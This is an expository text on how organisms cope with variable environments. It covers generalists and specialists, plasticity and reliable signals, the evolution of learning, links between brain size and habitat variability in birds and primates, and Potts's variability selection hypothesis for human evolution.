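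The disadvantage of being a generalist may also grow over time. Organisms that are not yet close to the trade-off curve can improve in both environments at once, and they face the trade-off only when they reach the curve. *The problem of mediocre generalists* describes an experiment in which generalists at first adapted to several resources as fast as specialists did, but fell behind over longer periods.

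Dutilleul, Réale and colleagues (2017), in *Adaptation costs to constant and alternating polluted environments*, found no extra disadvantage to being a generalist in the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. They kept six populations of 500 worms in each of four environments for 22 generations: clean, uranium, high salt, and alternating between uranium and high salt every generation. At first each pollutant cut fertility by about 60%.

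At generation 18 the researchers moved worms from every group into uranium and into salt, and gave them three generations to settle before measuring them. Worms from the alternating environment left more offspring in uranium than the salt-adapted worms did, and more in salt than the uranium-adapted worms did. They also did about as well as, or better than, each specialist in its own environment.

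All three groups that had evolved with pollution were less fertile than the control worms when they returned to clean conditions. Tolerating pollution thus reduced their fertility, but worms that tolerated two pollutants lost no more than those that tolerated one. Tolerance to uranium and tolerance to salt may have been easy to combine, because adapting to uranium also brought some benefits in salt.

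A generalist can also be at a disadvantage to specialists without any direct trade-off. If conditions change only between generations, selection acts on the genes that matter in the cold only during cold years. Useful mutations in those genes spread more slowly, and harmful ones last longer, than in a lineage that always lives in the cold. Generalists can partly make up for this if their wider range gives them larger populations, which produce more mutations.

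Researchers have tried to tell these explanations apart in *E. coli* that had specialized on one food for 20,000 generations. The bacteria lost the ability to use other foods soon after they adapted to the new one, and lines with unusually high mutation rates lost no more than the others. Both findings point to a trade-off. But when other researchers tested the lines on more foods after 50,000 generations, those with high mutation rates had lost more than the others. Trade-offs may therefore dominate early and accumulated mutations much later.

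### Speed, signals and the best response

A genotype that cannot produce generalists without losing much fitness may still cope with change in other ways, such as plasticity or varied offspring. A population can also evolve along with slow changes, which biologists call adaptive or genetic tracking. *Genomic signatures of local adaptation to the degree of environmental predictability* adds that tracking may preserve a lot of genetic diversity in species with banks of dormant seeds or eggs.

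In the simulations by Botero and colleagues, each of these responses did best in a different range of speed and predictability of environmental change. *Evolution of anticipatory effects mediated by epigenetic changes* divides the range where plasticity evolves using a parameter R, which is larger when the environment changes more slowly. Some kind of plasticity evolved consistently up to an R of about 100, but reversible plasticity, in which an organism can change back, evolved only when R was 10 or less.

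Maloney, Ye and colleagues (2026) describe another response to changing environments in *Drift in individual behavioral phenotype as a strategy for unpredictable worlds*. They followed 252 fruit flies in small circular arenas for up to 30 days. Each fly tended to circle more in one direction, but this preference wandered over hours and days without any outside cue. Among ten inbred strains, preferences wandered more in some than in others, and this did not depend on how much the flies differed from one another at the start of adulthood. Since the amount of wandering has a genetic basis, selection could in principle change it.

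The researchers then asked when it would help an animal to change at random during its life. Suppose that the environment is in one of two states, that only animals of the matching type survive, and that the state changes with probability p in each period. If a fraction f of the animals switches type in each period, the long-run growth rate is, apart from a constant,

p ln(f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

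This is highest when f = p. If the environment changes in one period out of ten, a tenth of the animals should switch in each period. The result still holds if animals have more offspring in one state than in the other. The same rule applies to Cohen's seeds when the yield in good years is very large, but here the same individuals change.

In a more detailed simulation, the environment varied along a continuous scale, and an animal was more likely to survive the closer its preference was to current conditions. When the environment fluctuated very fast, the best strategy was no variation in preference, either between individuals or within a life. Fast swings average out over a lifetime, so every animal did best by suiting the average conditions. Small swings also favored no variation. Larger and somewhat slower swings favored random change in preference within a life, and still slower ones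 favored variation between individuals. Random change was more useful to animals that took longer to mature, because they had to survive more swings before they could breed.

When the researchers applied the model to records of real conditions, such as temperature and wind speed, about 12% of the records favored at least some random change within an animal's lifetime. The wandering preferences of real flies may still be a harmless by-product of some other trait, so this result does not show that they evolved for this reason. The simulated animals also had no signals to follow.

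The table puts these results together. It is only a rough guide, because the simulations make different assumptions about costs and lifetimes.

| Conditions change | Good signals | No useful signals |
|---|---|---|
| Many times in a lifetime | Reversible plasticity | One fixed type that suits the average |
| Once or a few times before maturity | Reversible plasticity | Random change within a life |
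| Every few generations | Plasticity | Varied offspring |
| Over hundreds of generations | Genetic tracking | Genetic tracking |

How slowly conditions must change for tracking to be the better strategy is especially uncertain. Maloney and colleagues cite earlier work on fruit flies' temperature preferences. In that work, tracking did better when conditions changed over years, which is only several fly lifetimes, and producing varied offspring did better when they changed over months.

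The few experiments that test this map do not always support it. *Evolution of thermal tolerance and phenotypic plasticity* reports an experiment in which temperature changed slowly and predictably, with each swing lasting longer than a generation, so theory predicted genetic tracking. Instead, half of the replicate populations adapted to the warm extreme and the rest to a less extreme temperature. The researchers suggest that the swings were too large for the populations to keep up, and they compare the split to diversified bet-hedging. But the split was between separate populations, so it does not show that one genotype produced both kinds of individual. *Variation in developmental rates is not linked to environmental unpredictability*, a study of annual killifish, notes that most research that considers plasticity and bet-hedging together has been theoretical.

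Botero and colleagues also simulated shifts in the pattern of environmental change itself. Populations could usually evolve to cope with a new pattern, even a very different one, if the same kind of response was still best. If another kind was needed, most populations collapsed quickly and many died out. Near a boundary on the map, a small change in speed or predictability could be enough to cause such a collapse.

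A population that adjusts well to a reliable signal could still be unprepared if that signal becomes unreliable. Suppose its members grow thick coats when autumn days are cold, and cold autumns then stop predicting cold winters. Every individual still follows the signal, so in a bad year nearly all of them have the wrong coat. While the signal was reliable, selection removed most or all of the genotypes that ignored it or produced varied offspring.

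### Why plasticity needs reliable signals

A simple calculation shows how reliable a signal has to be. Suppose that two conditions are equally likely. An organism that develops the matching form scores 1, and one that develops the wrong form scores 0.2. Being able to develop either form costs 0.05. A generalist scores 0.7 in both conditions. If the signal is right with probability q, the plastic organism scores on average

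q + 0.2(1 − q) − 0.05 = 0.15 + 0.8q

The plastic organism scores 0.87 and beats the generalist when the signal is right 90% of the time, but it scores 0.63 and loses when the signal is right only 60% of the time. The two break even when the signal is right about 69% of the time.

This assumes that individuals receive separate signals, so some are right while others are wrong. If they all follow the same signal, everyone with the genotype is right or wrong together, and selection favors the genotype with the higher geometric mean fitness. The signal then has to be right about 83% of the time for the adjustable genotype to win. So when the environment becomes less predictable, selection can replace an adjustable organism with one that stays the same in all conditions.

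According to *Aberrant clones*, adaptive plasticity also needs genetic variation in how individuals respond to signals, because without it selection has nothing to act on. *Is there plasticity in developmental instability?* adds that other responses can replace plasticity if conditions change too often or by too much, because adjusting then does more harm than good.

But uncertainty can favor adjustable organisms when it is temporary. *The evolution of reversible plasticity in stable environments* models organisms that each live in one unchanging environment but do not know at first which one it is. They develop gradually while gathering information, so they sometimes specialize in the wrong direction, and the ability to undo that specialization can then evolve. Their uncertainty is temporary because they keep receiving informative signals. Learning, which is a form of plasticity, also depends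 on continuing to receive such signals.

Vinton, Ibbott and colleagues (2025), in *Environmental predictability drives different routes to adaptation*, compared predictable and random temperature changes. They kept three populations of fruit flies in each of three regimes for 11 generations. The first regime was a constant 27°C. The second went through eight temperatures between 21°C and 33°C in a regular daily cycle. The third used the same eight temperatures in a random order, which the researchers reshuffled every Monday.

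They measured flies taken straight from these regimes and flies whose recent ancestors had spent two generations at 27°C. Those two generations should remove most effects of the parents' surroundings, so any remaining differences are probably genetic. Each fly then lived at one of five constant temperatures from 23°C to 31°C.

Among flies taken straight from their regimes, those from random heat had a death rate about 21% higher at any given age than those from the constant temperature. After the two generations at 27°C, this difference was no longer significant, but females from random heat laid about a quarter fewer eggs. Flies from the predictable cycle laid as many eggs as those from the constant temperature. Their lives were shorter at first, but after ten generations they lived longer than flies from the other regimes.

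Random heat therefore did more harm than predictable heat, but Vinton and colleagues found no sign that either regime had changed the flies' plasticity, meaning how strongly their survival and egg-laying responded to temperature. They suggest that the lower egg production after random heat could be a form of conservative bet-hedging. However, they did not show that laying fewer eggs made the flies' success steadier, so the drop may just be a harmful effect of the erratic heat. They also cite experiments in which the alga *Dunaliella salina* evolved less plasticity under unpredictable conditions and a related fruit fly's plasticity did not change.

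The fly experiment was a fairly mild test of unpredictability. The random order of temperatures repeated daily for a week, so after the first day the next six were predictable in principle. Each fly also experienced the full range of temperatures many times in its life, and the simulations suggest that a fixed type suited to the average should do well under those conditions. The flies came from a stock kept at a steady 25°C for decades, which may have had little genetic variation in plasticity for selection to act on.

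## Learning and large brains in variable habitats

An animal that learns can use the results of its own actions instead of relying on a signal such as day length. Whether this helps depends on how long those results continue to predict future ones.

### When learning pays

In 1991 the behavioral ecologist David Stephens asked what pattern of change makes learning worthwhile. In *On the Evolution of Learning*, Bergman and Feldman (1994) summarize his conclusion that learning is useful for dealing with events that change between generations but are regular within a generation. If conditions never change, an inherited response works as well without the drawbacks of learning. If they change completely at random, past experience doesn't help predict what comes next.

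An invented example shows both limits. Suppose an insect lives for ten days and visits one flower a day, either red or blue. Only one color has nectar on any given day, so one visit is enough to tell which. One type is born with a fixed preference for red. The other picks a color at random on its first day and then goes each day to whichever color had nectar the day before. The table gives the average number of days on which each type feeds.

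| Which color has nectar | Born preferring red | Learner |
|---|---|---|
| Always red | 10 | 9.5 |
| One color for a whole generation, red or blue with equal probability | 5 | 9.5 |
| Random each day, red half the time | 5 | 5 |
| Random each day, red 80% of the time | 8 | 6.6 |

The learner does best only when the color changes between generations but stays the same within them. Every insect born preferring red then starves in the first blue generation. A bet-hedging genotype that produced equal numbers of red-preferring and blue-preferring insects would survive, but half its members would starve in every generation. Learning does better than hedging because each insect can find out whether it is in a red or a blue generation.

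When the color with nectar changes at random from day to day, the learner's memory doesn't help and can hurt. If red has nectar 80% of the time, the learner does worse than the insect born preferring red, because it abandons red after every day that red is empty. A learner that remembered more days would eventually settle on red, but would still do no better than an insect born preferring red.

Evolution favors learning when choosing from recent experience is right more often than making the best inherited choice, by enough to outweigh the disadvantages of learning. Dunlap and Stephens (2009), in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, studied this question in fruit flies. Aimee Dunlap's doctoral thesis, Dunlap-Lehtilä (2009), *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory*, describes the experiment, which varied how reliable a fly's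 experience was and how consistently the same action was best. Over 30 generations, the combination of the two determined whether learning or non-learning evolved.

In a second experiment, the flies evolved for 40 generations in environments where smells and colors differed in reliability. Flies whose ancestors had lived with reliable smells learned better about smells than about colors, and the reverse was true where colors had been reliable. Dunlap and Stephens (2014), in *Experimental evolution of prepared learning*, describe such flies as prepared to learn from particular experiences, a narrower ability than general adaptability.

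Mery and Kawecki (2004), in *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference in Drosophila*, found that flies evolved better learning even when the same choice was always the right one, which seems to conflict with Stephens's account. Le (2026), in *The forces at hand*, offers a possible explanation. In Le's mathematical model, each gene either fixes one part of an animal's behavior or leaves it open for the animal to work out by trial and error. While some inherited settings are still wrong, leaving a gene open can help, because the animal may find the right setting. Once all the inherited settings are right, leaving a gene open only wastes time in an environment that never changes. So the flies' improvement might have been temporary, although Mery and Kawecki's experiment did not test Le's model.

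An open gene is protected from becoming out of date when the environment changes between generations. Le's formula weighs this benefit against the time lost to guessing. With 20 genes, 1,000 guesses per lifetime and a coin toss for each open setting, leaving one gene open is worthwhile if the environment changes in more than about 2% of generations. Leaving a sixth open is worthwhile only above about 45%, because each extra open gene doubles the time needed to guess correctly. These thresholds are probably too high, since the formula covers only the next generation and an out-of-date gene would also handicap later ones. In the model, copying successful animals reduces the time lost to guessing, but learning is still never advantageous in a constant environment where the inherited settings are already right.

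### What large brains are for and what they cost

Biologists cannot give the same learning test to a thousand species, so they often compare brains instead. Because larger animals have larger brains, the usual measure is relative brain size, which is how much larger or smaller a species' brain is than expected for its body size. In birds, relative brain size is associated with solving problems and inventing new ways of feeding, but it measures the ability to learn only indirectly.

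According to the cognitive buffer hypothesis, large brains evolved because they help animals survive changing conditions. When one food runs out, an animal with a large brain might remember another feeding place or try an unfamiliar food.

*Big Brains and Changing Environments* (Heesom-Green, Shock and Nitschke, 2026) describes the expensive brain hypothesis, which holds that a species can sustain a larger brain only if it takes in more energy or diverts energy from something else. Brains need energy even when food is scarcest, so a habitat with long shortages could keep them small.

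The cognitive buffer and expensive brain hypotheses can both be true, since the first is about the benefit of a large brain and the second is about the energy it uses. But where food supplies vary a lot, the first predicts larger brains, while the second predicts smaller ones unless the animals can keep their own intake steady.

### Brain size and habitat in birds

Birds are a good group for testing these ideas because some live all year in the Arctic while others never leave a rainforest. For *Environmental variation and the evolution of large brains in birds*, Sayol, Maspons and colleagues (2016) measured the internal volume of 4,744 museum skulls from 1,217 species by filling them with lead shot. They also used 15 years of satellite data to estimate how much plant growth varied and how long snow covered the ground in each species' range. Their main analysis covered the 835 species that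 stay in the same region all year.

Birds in more variable places had larger brains for their body size, but the association was weak. Environmental variation explained about 4% of the differences in brain size that remained after accounting for body size. In the model, an increase of one standard deviation on the main scale of variability went with a brain about 4% larger. The association was much stronger in some groups. Variability explained 19% of the differences among woodpeckers and their relatives (31 species) and 44% among owls (21 species). The order that includes grouse and pheasants (22 species) showed a slight trend in the opposite direction, but it was not statistically significant.

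Most of this variability may have been predictable. The main scale combined seasonal change, snow cover and variation from year to year, because all three increase toward the poles. Winter is harsh, but it comes every year and the days shorten beforehand. A second scale mostly measured variation between years in warmer regions, such as occasional droughts. Birds that scored higher on it also had larger brains, though the increase was only about 2% per standard deviation. This is better evidence that unpredictability matters, but even a drought may be predictable to a bird that can learn which pools dry up last.

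The association held when Sayol and colleagues accounted for diet, habitat, time spent in the nest and several aspects of social life. It disappeared in migratory birds, which avoid the worst season by leaving. Migrants had smaller brains than residents, and brains were smaller in migrants that flew farther. This fits both hypotheses, since migrants experience less variation and spend a lot of energy on flying.

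### Which came first

If birds with large brains tend to live in variable habitats, those habitats may have favored larger brains, or birds that already had large brains may have been better at moving into them. Something else may also have affected both. The correlation across living species would look the same in each case, however many species it included.

Fristoe, Iwaniuk and Botero (2017), in *Big brains stabilize populations and facilitate colonization of variable habitats in birds*, examined whether large brains evolved before or after birds colonized variable habitats. They first used yearly counts of 126 species of North American land birds to test whether large brains help birds cope with variation. Populations of small-brained species fluctuated more in variable environments than in stable ones, while populations of large-brained species were fairly steady in both. This supports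 the mechanism that the cognitive buffer hypothesis assumes.

The result was less secure after accounting for how crowding limits population growth. That check was possible for only 27 species, and the buffering effect was statistically significant on 41% of the 1,000 evolutionary trees tested.

They then reconstructed the evolutionary history of 1,288 species that do not migrate, labeling each as having a large or a smaller brain and as living in a variable or a stable environment. They used a statistical model to estimate how readily lineages had moved between these combinations. If variable environments drive the evolution of large brains, lineages should have moved from smaller to large brains more readily in variable environments than in stable ones.

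Variable environments did not make large brains more likely to evolve, wherever the researchers set the cutoffs between large and smaller brains or between variable and stable environments. Parrots and hornbills, for example, seem to have evolved large brains without any special exposure to harsh or variable climates. Under one set of cutoffs, large brains were even somewhat more likely to evolve in stable environments. But large-brained lineages generally moved into variable environments more readily than others did, except when the cutoffs were very high.

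Sayol and colleagues had also reconstructed the birds' history, and their results were consistent with brains growing after birds moved to higher latitudes. They first worked out which lineages had moved where, then estimated the brain size that evolution tended toward in each region. They acknowledged that they could not rule out that large-brained birds were better at settling in the north, which could produce the same result. The model used by Fristoe and colleagues allowed brain size to affect the chance of moving, as well as moving to affect brain size, so it is a better test of which came first.

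The analysis still has weaknesses. The researchers had to sort continuous differences into two categories, and they inferred ancestral habitats from where living species are found. A climate can also change around a lineage that never moves. Fristoe and colleagues note that large-brained birds may have survived in regions that became variable while others died out. They add that a parrot in a stable climate may have to keep track of trees that fruit at different times and places. If that counts as variability, the cognitive buffer hypothesis explains more cases but becomes harder to falsify.

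Species that people have moved to new regions give cleaner evidence on whether larger-brained animals do better in unfamiliar places, because their brains evolved before the move. Amiel, Tingley and Shine (2011), in *Smart Moves*, found that amphibians and reptiles with larger relative brain sizes were more likely to establish themselves after introduction. The pattern held in six of seven regions of the world. In Australasia, smaller-brained species did better, perhaps because resources there are too scarce to support a large brain. The colonization explanation requires this link between brain size and success, but introductions cannot show what made the brains large.

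There is also some evidence that changing conditions favor larger brains within a species. Gigi Wagnon and Charles Brown reported in 2020 that cliff swallows with smaller brains were more likely to die during harsh weather. If differences in brain size are partly inherited, such deaths would gradually increase average brain size. Even if this selection occurs, it may not have produced the large brains of parrots or crows. In a simulation by Heesom-Green and colleagues, larger artificial neural networks evolved mainly in constant environments and later helped in unpredictable ones.

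Other influences on brain size may be stronger. Hardie and Cooney (2022), in *Sociality, ecology and developmental constraints predict variation in brain size across birds*, compared 1,886 species and found that how chicks develop and how birds forage had highly significant effects on brain size. They suggest that foraging methods matter because some demand complex movements. A species that needs precise movements to find food might evolve a large brain for that reason, and only later become good at surviving winter.

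### Primates and steady diets

In their studies of primates, Janneke van Woerden, Carel van Schaik and Karin Isler distinguished how much a habitat's food supply changes over the year from how much an animal's own diet changes. A monkey in a very seasonal forest may eat almost equally well all year if it knows where to find other foods.

A 2010 study of lemurs and lorises found that species with more seasonal diets had smaller brains, as the expensive brain hypothesis predicts. In Old World monkeys and apes, a 2012 study by the same researchers and Erik Willems found no relationship between brain size and the seasonality of the habitat. But species with larger brains buffered seasonal changes more, meaning that their diets were steadier than their habitats would suggest.

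These results partly support each hypothesis. Large-brained monkeys and apes seem to even out their food supply, as the cognitive buffer hypothesis predicts. They may also have to, because a large brain tolerates energy shortages poorly. Large brains could therefore have evolved because they helped steady the diet, or because the diet was already steady enough to support them. Which came first is as hard to determine here as it is in birds.

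Frogs fit the expensive brain hypothesis better. Yi Luo and colleagues reported in 2017 that frog species in more seasonal places have smaller brains. Comparisons across these groups do not show that species in variable habitats generally have larger brains.

### Two ways to survive the same winter

The grouse that puzzled Sayol and colleagues are part of a wider pattern. Fristoe and Botero (2019), in *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats*, divided the world into six climate regions and examined the brains of 1,280 resident bird species. In most regions, relative brain size followed a bell-shaped curve. The regions with the coldest and least predictable temperatures had more species than expected with very large or very small brains, and almost none in between. To check that this was not chance, Fristoe and Botero drew the same number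 of species at random from the whole world 10,000 times. Migratory birds, which escape the winter, showed no such split.

Almost all the small-brained birds that survive these winters eat buds, twigs or conifer needles, which are plentiful even in deep snow. This food is tough and takes a large gut to digest. In *Big brains or big guts* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2019), Fristoe says that gut tissue, like brain tissue, uses a lot of energy, so it is hard to maintain much of both. Small-brained birds in these places also raise many young each year, so their populations can recover after a deadly winter. Large-brained species cannot easily do this because their young need long care.

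An experiment on guppies gives some support to these trade-offs. In 2013, Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues reported that fish they had bred for larger brains had smaller guts and fewer offspring than fish bred for smaller brains. The birds' differences in diet and breeding could still have arisen for other reasons, and Fristoe and Botero think that grouse probably had their traits before they faced harsh winters. The link between large brains and a low share of plant material in the diet also fell just short of significance when Fristoe and Botero calculated relative brain size in a simpler way.

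Small-bodied birds with small brains are almost entirely absent from the most variable regions. Larger birds burn less energy per gram of body weight and can store more fat, so they can go longer without food. Fristoe and Botero point out that small-brained birds in these regions may instead need large bodies to hold a large gut. If fat storage explains their size, they survive shortages partly by carrying reserves, while large-brained birds survive them by finding food.

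### Fat and brains as alternative buffers

In 2011 Ana Navarrete, van Schaik and Isler compared the organs of 100 mammal species, including 23 primates, to test the older "expensive tissue hypothesis" that smaller guts freed the energy for larger brains to evolve. After adjusting for body weight without fat, they found no sign that species with larger brains had smaller guts, or less of any other organ that uses a lot of energy. But species with larger brains tended to have less body fat. Navarrete and her colleagues proposed that storing fat and having a large brain are alternative ways of avoiding starvation.

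The weight of fat is a likelier reason than a simple shortage of energy for a species with more fat to have a smaller brain, because fat takes little energy to maintain. A heavy animal uses more energy to move and is less agile, which limits how well it can search for food. It therefore benefits less from a large brain, which still uses just as much energy.

If this explanation is right, the trade-off should be strongest in animals that climb. Sandra Heldstab, van Schaik and Isler tested this in 2016 with 120 mammal species, using seasonal changes in body weight as an indirect measure of fat storage. Among species that lived in trees, those whose weight changed more had smaller brains, but the relationship was not significant among species that lived mainly on the ground. A species can therefore have both a large brain and a lot of fat, as humans do. Because these studies compare living species,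 they cannot show whether fat came first and made a large brain less useful, or a large brain came first and made fat less useful.

The famine example from the discussion of reserves shows why fat reserves and a larger brain might replace each other. In that example, the bird's famine had a 50% chance of ending each day, and each unit of fat lowered the bird's chance of survival by 0.05 because of predators. Suppose a larger brain helps the bird find other food, which raises the daily chance that its shortage will end to 75%. The table gives the bird's chance of survival, ignoring any disadvantages of the larger brain.

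| Units of fat | Smaller brain | Larger brain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.888 |
| 2 | 0.775 | 0.884 |
| 3 | 0.788 | 0.846 |

With the larger brain, the best fat reserve falls from 3 units to 1. The larger brain adds 0.25 to the survival of a bird with no fat but only about 0.06 to that of a bird with 3 units, so each buffer makes the other less valuable. If maintaining the larger brain lowers survival by less than 0.10, the bird does best with that brain and 1 unit of fat. If it lowers survival by more, the bird does best with the smaller brain and 3 units. A small difference in this survival penalty could therefore lead one of two similar species to evolve a larger brain and the other to evolve larger fat reserves.

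In these circumstances, flexible cognition and large reserves would tend not to evolve together, provided that the brain's main effect is to shorten shortages. But a brain can also make reserves easier to keep. Fristoe and Botero list hiding food among the ways that large-brained northern birds get through the winter, and hidden food is useful only to a bird that can find it again. The best reserve size increases as storage gets easier, so a bird whose memory made storage easy enough would hoard more than a less capable bird, even though it could also find more food during the famine.

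## Variability selection and human intelligence

Human ancestors left enough skulls and stone tools for researchers to compare the growth of their brains and skills with records of ancient climate. Richard Potts has argued since 1996 that these ancestors became adaptable because their environment kept changing, so no single way of life stayed best for long. If he is right, human intelligence evolved partly because the environment was unstable.

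### One habitat or many

For much of the twentieth century, most researchers accepted the savanna hypothesis, which holds that upright walking, larger brains, toolmaking and hunting evolved to solve the problems of life in the open as Africa dried out and grassland replaced forest. Two years after first proposing his alternative, Potts compared this hypothesis in *Environmental Hypotheses of Hominin Evolution* with evidence from the sites of early hominins (humans and their upright-walking relatives since the split from chimpanzees). The oldest hominin recognized at the time, *Ardipithecus ramidus*, lived 4.4 million years ago in a wooded part of what is now Ethiopia. Chemical traces in ancient soils suggest that East Africa had little consistently open savanna until less than a million years ago.

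Some researchers had responded by replacing the savanna with woodland in their accounts. Potts objected that this still tied hominins to one habitat. He also doubted that seasons could explain human adaptability, because they return in every generation and animals adapt to their regular pattern. He emphasized slower changes, which could turn a lake into a grassy plain over thousands of years and present hominins with problems their recent ancestors had never faced.

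Oxygen in the shells of tiny sea creatures supports his claim that climate swings grew. The ratio of heavy to light oxygen in the shells rises when the ocean cools and ice sheets expand. Until five or six million years ago, the ratio varied by 0.3 to 0.8 parts per thousand within any million years, and after that the range widened. In the past 700,000 years, single swings lasting about 100,000 years have covered 1.5 parts per thousand or more. That is larger than the cooling trend behind the savanna hypothesis, which has changed the average ratio by about 1.4 parts per thousand since the late Miocene.

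Hominins also lived through large changes on land. At Olorgesailie, a former lake basin in southern Kenya, Potts counted 16 major reorganizations of lake and land between 992,000 and 493,000 years ago, or one every 31,000 years on average. People left stone tools there whether the lake was large, small or gone. At Combe Grenal, a rock shelter in France, Neanderthals left tools both when the area was glacial steppe and when it was temperate forest. They switched from red deer to reindeer after the climate turned cold, but were slow to do it.

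Tools in many kinds of layer are weaker evidence of adaptability than they seem. A layer can cover thousands of years, and Potts notes that toolmakers did not occupy Olorgesailie continuously. One group may have stayed and adjusted, or it may have left and another arrived once conditions settled. Potts acknowledges that many species avoid adapting by following their preferred habitat as it moves. His case depends on hominins having done this less than other animals.

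### How instability could select for versatility

Suppose a region alternates between woodland and grassland. Genes that suit grassland spread in the dry periods and become a handicap in the wet ones. Genes that help their carriers cope with either habitat may never be the best in any one period, but they lose less each time the habitat changes. Potts calls the long-run success of such genes variability selection. Potts and Faith (2015), in *Alternating high and low climate variability*, add that this selection would act on combinations of genes, including those that regulate other genes. They also note that too quick a return to stable conditions could interrupt it.

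Variability selection resembles conservative bet-hedging, but a bet-hedging plant cannot adjust to the year's conditions, whereas the organisms that variability selection favors can respond to their surroundings. Potts and Faith use "variability" to refer to the inconsistent environment that drives selection, not to varied offspring.

The idea also goes further than ordinary plasticity, which links a familiar signal to a response that worked for earlier generations. Potts thinks that variability selection favors the ability to handle conditions no ancestor encountered. He agrees that natural selection cannot prepare a lineage for the future, but argues that a history of major changes can produce this ability without foresight. That would work if each change posed a somewhat new problem. If the environment only swung between the same two states, selection would favor people who could live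 in both, and they might be no better than anyone else at living in a third.

Timescale is a more serious difficulty. One of the main climate cycles in the tropics takes about 20,000 years, or 800 generations of 25 years. In simulations by Botero and colleagues, change this slow favored genetic tracking over flexibility. Versatile people also have to survive long periods in which specialists do better. If they leave 1% fewer descendants per generation than the local specialists, their ratio to specialists falls to about 2% of its starting value after 10,000 years. To recover in ten generations, they would need to leave 50% more descendants per generation than the specialists. With a 3% disadvantage, the ratio falls to about five millionths of its starting value, and versatile people would probably have vanished before the next change.

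Potts and Faith acknowledge that this part of the theory is controversial. In its defense, they cite an experiment in which bacteria that were initially less fit than their competitors eventually beat them because they had more potential for further adaptation. But Robert Woods and colleagues, who published that experiment in 2011, grew the bacteria in the same medium throughout. Their result shows that a lineage can recover from a temporary disadvantage, but not that changing conditions favor versatile individuals.

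The archaeologist Matt Grove modeled variability selection in 2011, and Potts and Faith cite his work as a test of whether the process is feasible. A simple calculation, separate from Grove's, shows the main condition. Let d be the distance between current conditions and those that suit an individual best, and let w be the breadth of conditions it tolerates. Suppose its fitness is proportional to

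(1/w) exp(−d²/2w²)

The factor 1/w means that a broadly tolerant individual does worse in ideal conditions. If everyone in a generation faces the same d, and d varies around zero with standard deviation s, the long-run growth rate is, apart from a constant,

r = −ln(w) − s²/2w²

This is highest when w = s, so the best breadth equals the typical mismatch between a population and its surroundings. A climate that changes slowly enough for the population to adapt genetically causes little mismatch, however much it eventually changes, and so favors little breadth. If s later halves, individuals with the old breadth fall behind those with half that breadth by about 27% per generation. Variability selection therefore needs repeated changes that are too fast for genetic adaptation, or a kind of versatility that reduces fitness very little when conditions are stable. A large brain is not an obvious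 example of such versatility, because it needs energy constantly.

Some of the changes at Olorgesailie may have been fast enough. Between 992,000 and 974,000 years ago the landscape changed five times, or about once every 3,600 years. That interval is still roughly 140 generations, although a change may have happened quickly once it began.

### Eight long unstable stages

Potts and Faith tested the hypothesis statistically. The Earth's axis wobbles in cycles of about 20,000 years, which changes how much sunlight the tropics receive in each season and strengthens or weakens the monsoon rains. The effect is larger when the Earth's orbit is more elongated, and the orbit changes shape in cycles of about 100,000 and 413,000 years. Potts and Faith therefore predicted from astronomical calculations alone when East Africa's climate should have swung most widely between wet and dry. They identified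 32 stages of high variability in the past five million years and concentrated on the eight longest, each lasting more than 192,000 years.

They first checked the predictions against two records from the sea floor. Dust blown into the Arabian Sea became more or less variable, as predicted, at 53 of the 60 boundaries between stages. Dark layers in the eastern Mediterranean, which formed when the Nile carried more fresh water, matched the predictions at 37 of 59 boundaries. About half would match by chance, so the dust record supports the scheme much more strongly than the dark layers do.

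Potts and Faith then tested whether important events in hominin evolution fell within the eight stages more often than expected by chance. The stages cover 43% of the five million years, so some events would fall within them by chance. To estimate how many, they placed the events at random across the whole period 5,000 times. An event counted as a match if any part of its estimated date range overlapped one of the eight stages.

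| Events in East Africa | Number | Matches | Chance of at least as many matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| First appearances of hominin species | 9 | 8 | 2.4% |
| Last appearances of hominin species | 7 | 4 | 69% |
| New stone technologies and migrations out of Africa | 7 | 6 | 4.1% |

New species and new technologies therefore clustered in unstable times, while extinctions did not. Potts and Faith consider this consistent with Grove's proposal that climate drove the origin of hominin species and competition drove their extinction. They also checked whether unstable stages simply preserve more fossils. These stages make up 47% of the time covered by East African fossil deposits, almost exactly the share expected from their length. At Hadar in Ethiopia, fossils of *Australopithecus afarensis* were about a quarter as common per unit of time in the unstable stage as outside it.

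The result depends heavily on a few dates. The stage that Potts and Faith link to the first *Homo erectus* began 1.888 million years ago, and they date the earliest East African fossil of the species to between 1.90 and 1.88 million years ago. The species therefore had at most 8,000 years of that stage in which to evolve, and it may have appeared before the stage began. The first *Homo* fossils, at 2.80 to 2.75 million years, also fall at the start of a stage, which began 2.795 million years ago. The test counts both as matches because it checks only for overlap, not whether the instability came first and lasted long enough to have caused anything. Potts and Faith reply that stages this long should be able to contain the delay between a cause and its first trace in the fossil record, but that does not apply to a species that appears at the start of a stage.

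New finds could weaken the pattern further. In 2020, Andy Herries and colleagues dated a *Homo erectus* skull from Drimolen in South Africa to about two million years ago, before the relevant stage. Potts and Faith counted only East African fossils, but if an equally old *H. erectus* fossil turned up there, seven of the nine species would match instead of eight. A rough calculation that gives each species the same chance of matching puts the probability of seven or more matches by luck at about one in ten. New dates could also strengthen the case, because the only technology that fails to match, the oldest known stone tools, misses a stage by just 13,000 years.

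The events may not be independent either. A new species, the tools it makes and its spread into Asia could all result from one development, but the random trials place each one separately.

Potts and Faith also examined where early *Homo* went after leaving Africa. By about 1.66 million years ago, hominins had reached northern China at 40° north and Java at 7° south. Ancient pollen from the Chinese site shows vegetation that ranged from about 60% dry grassland types to almost entirely woodland. A species that followed one kind of habitat would be unlikely to reach all these places, so *Homo erectus* was probably versatile. The evidence is weaker that African instability made it versatile, because, as with large-brained birds, the versatility may have come before the variable habitats.

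### Olorgesailie and the Middle Stone Age

The best-studied transition took place at Olorgesailie. Until about 500,000 years ago, people there made large hand axes, mostly from rock found within a few kilometers. By 320,000 years ago they were making the smaller, more varied tools of the Middle Stone Age. They also collected mineral pigments and used obsidian, a volcanic glass, brought from 25 to 50 kilometers away. These finds suggest wider travel or exchange between distant groups, and perhaps the use of symbols.

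Erosion removed the site's rock layers from most of the time between the two ways of life. In 2020, Potts and colleagues filled in the environmental history with a sediment core they had drilled about 24 kilometers away. They found a relatively stable supply of water and grass until about 400,000 years ago. After that, movements of the Earth's crust broke up the landscape, and fresh water, grassland and tree cover began to fluctuate more and more. Other species had replaced most of the large grazing mammals by the time the new tools appeared.

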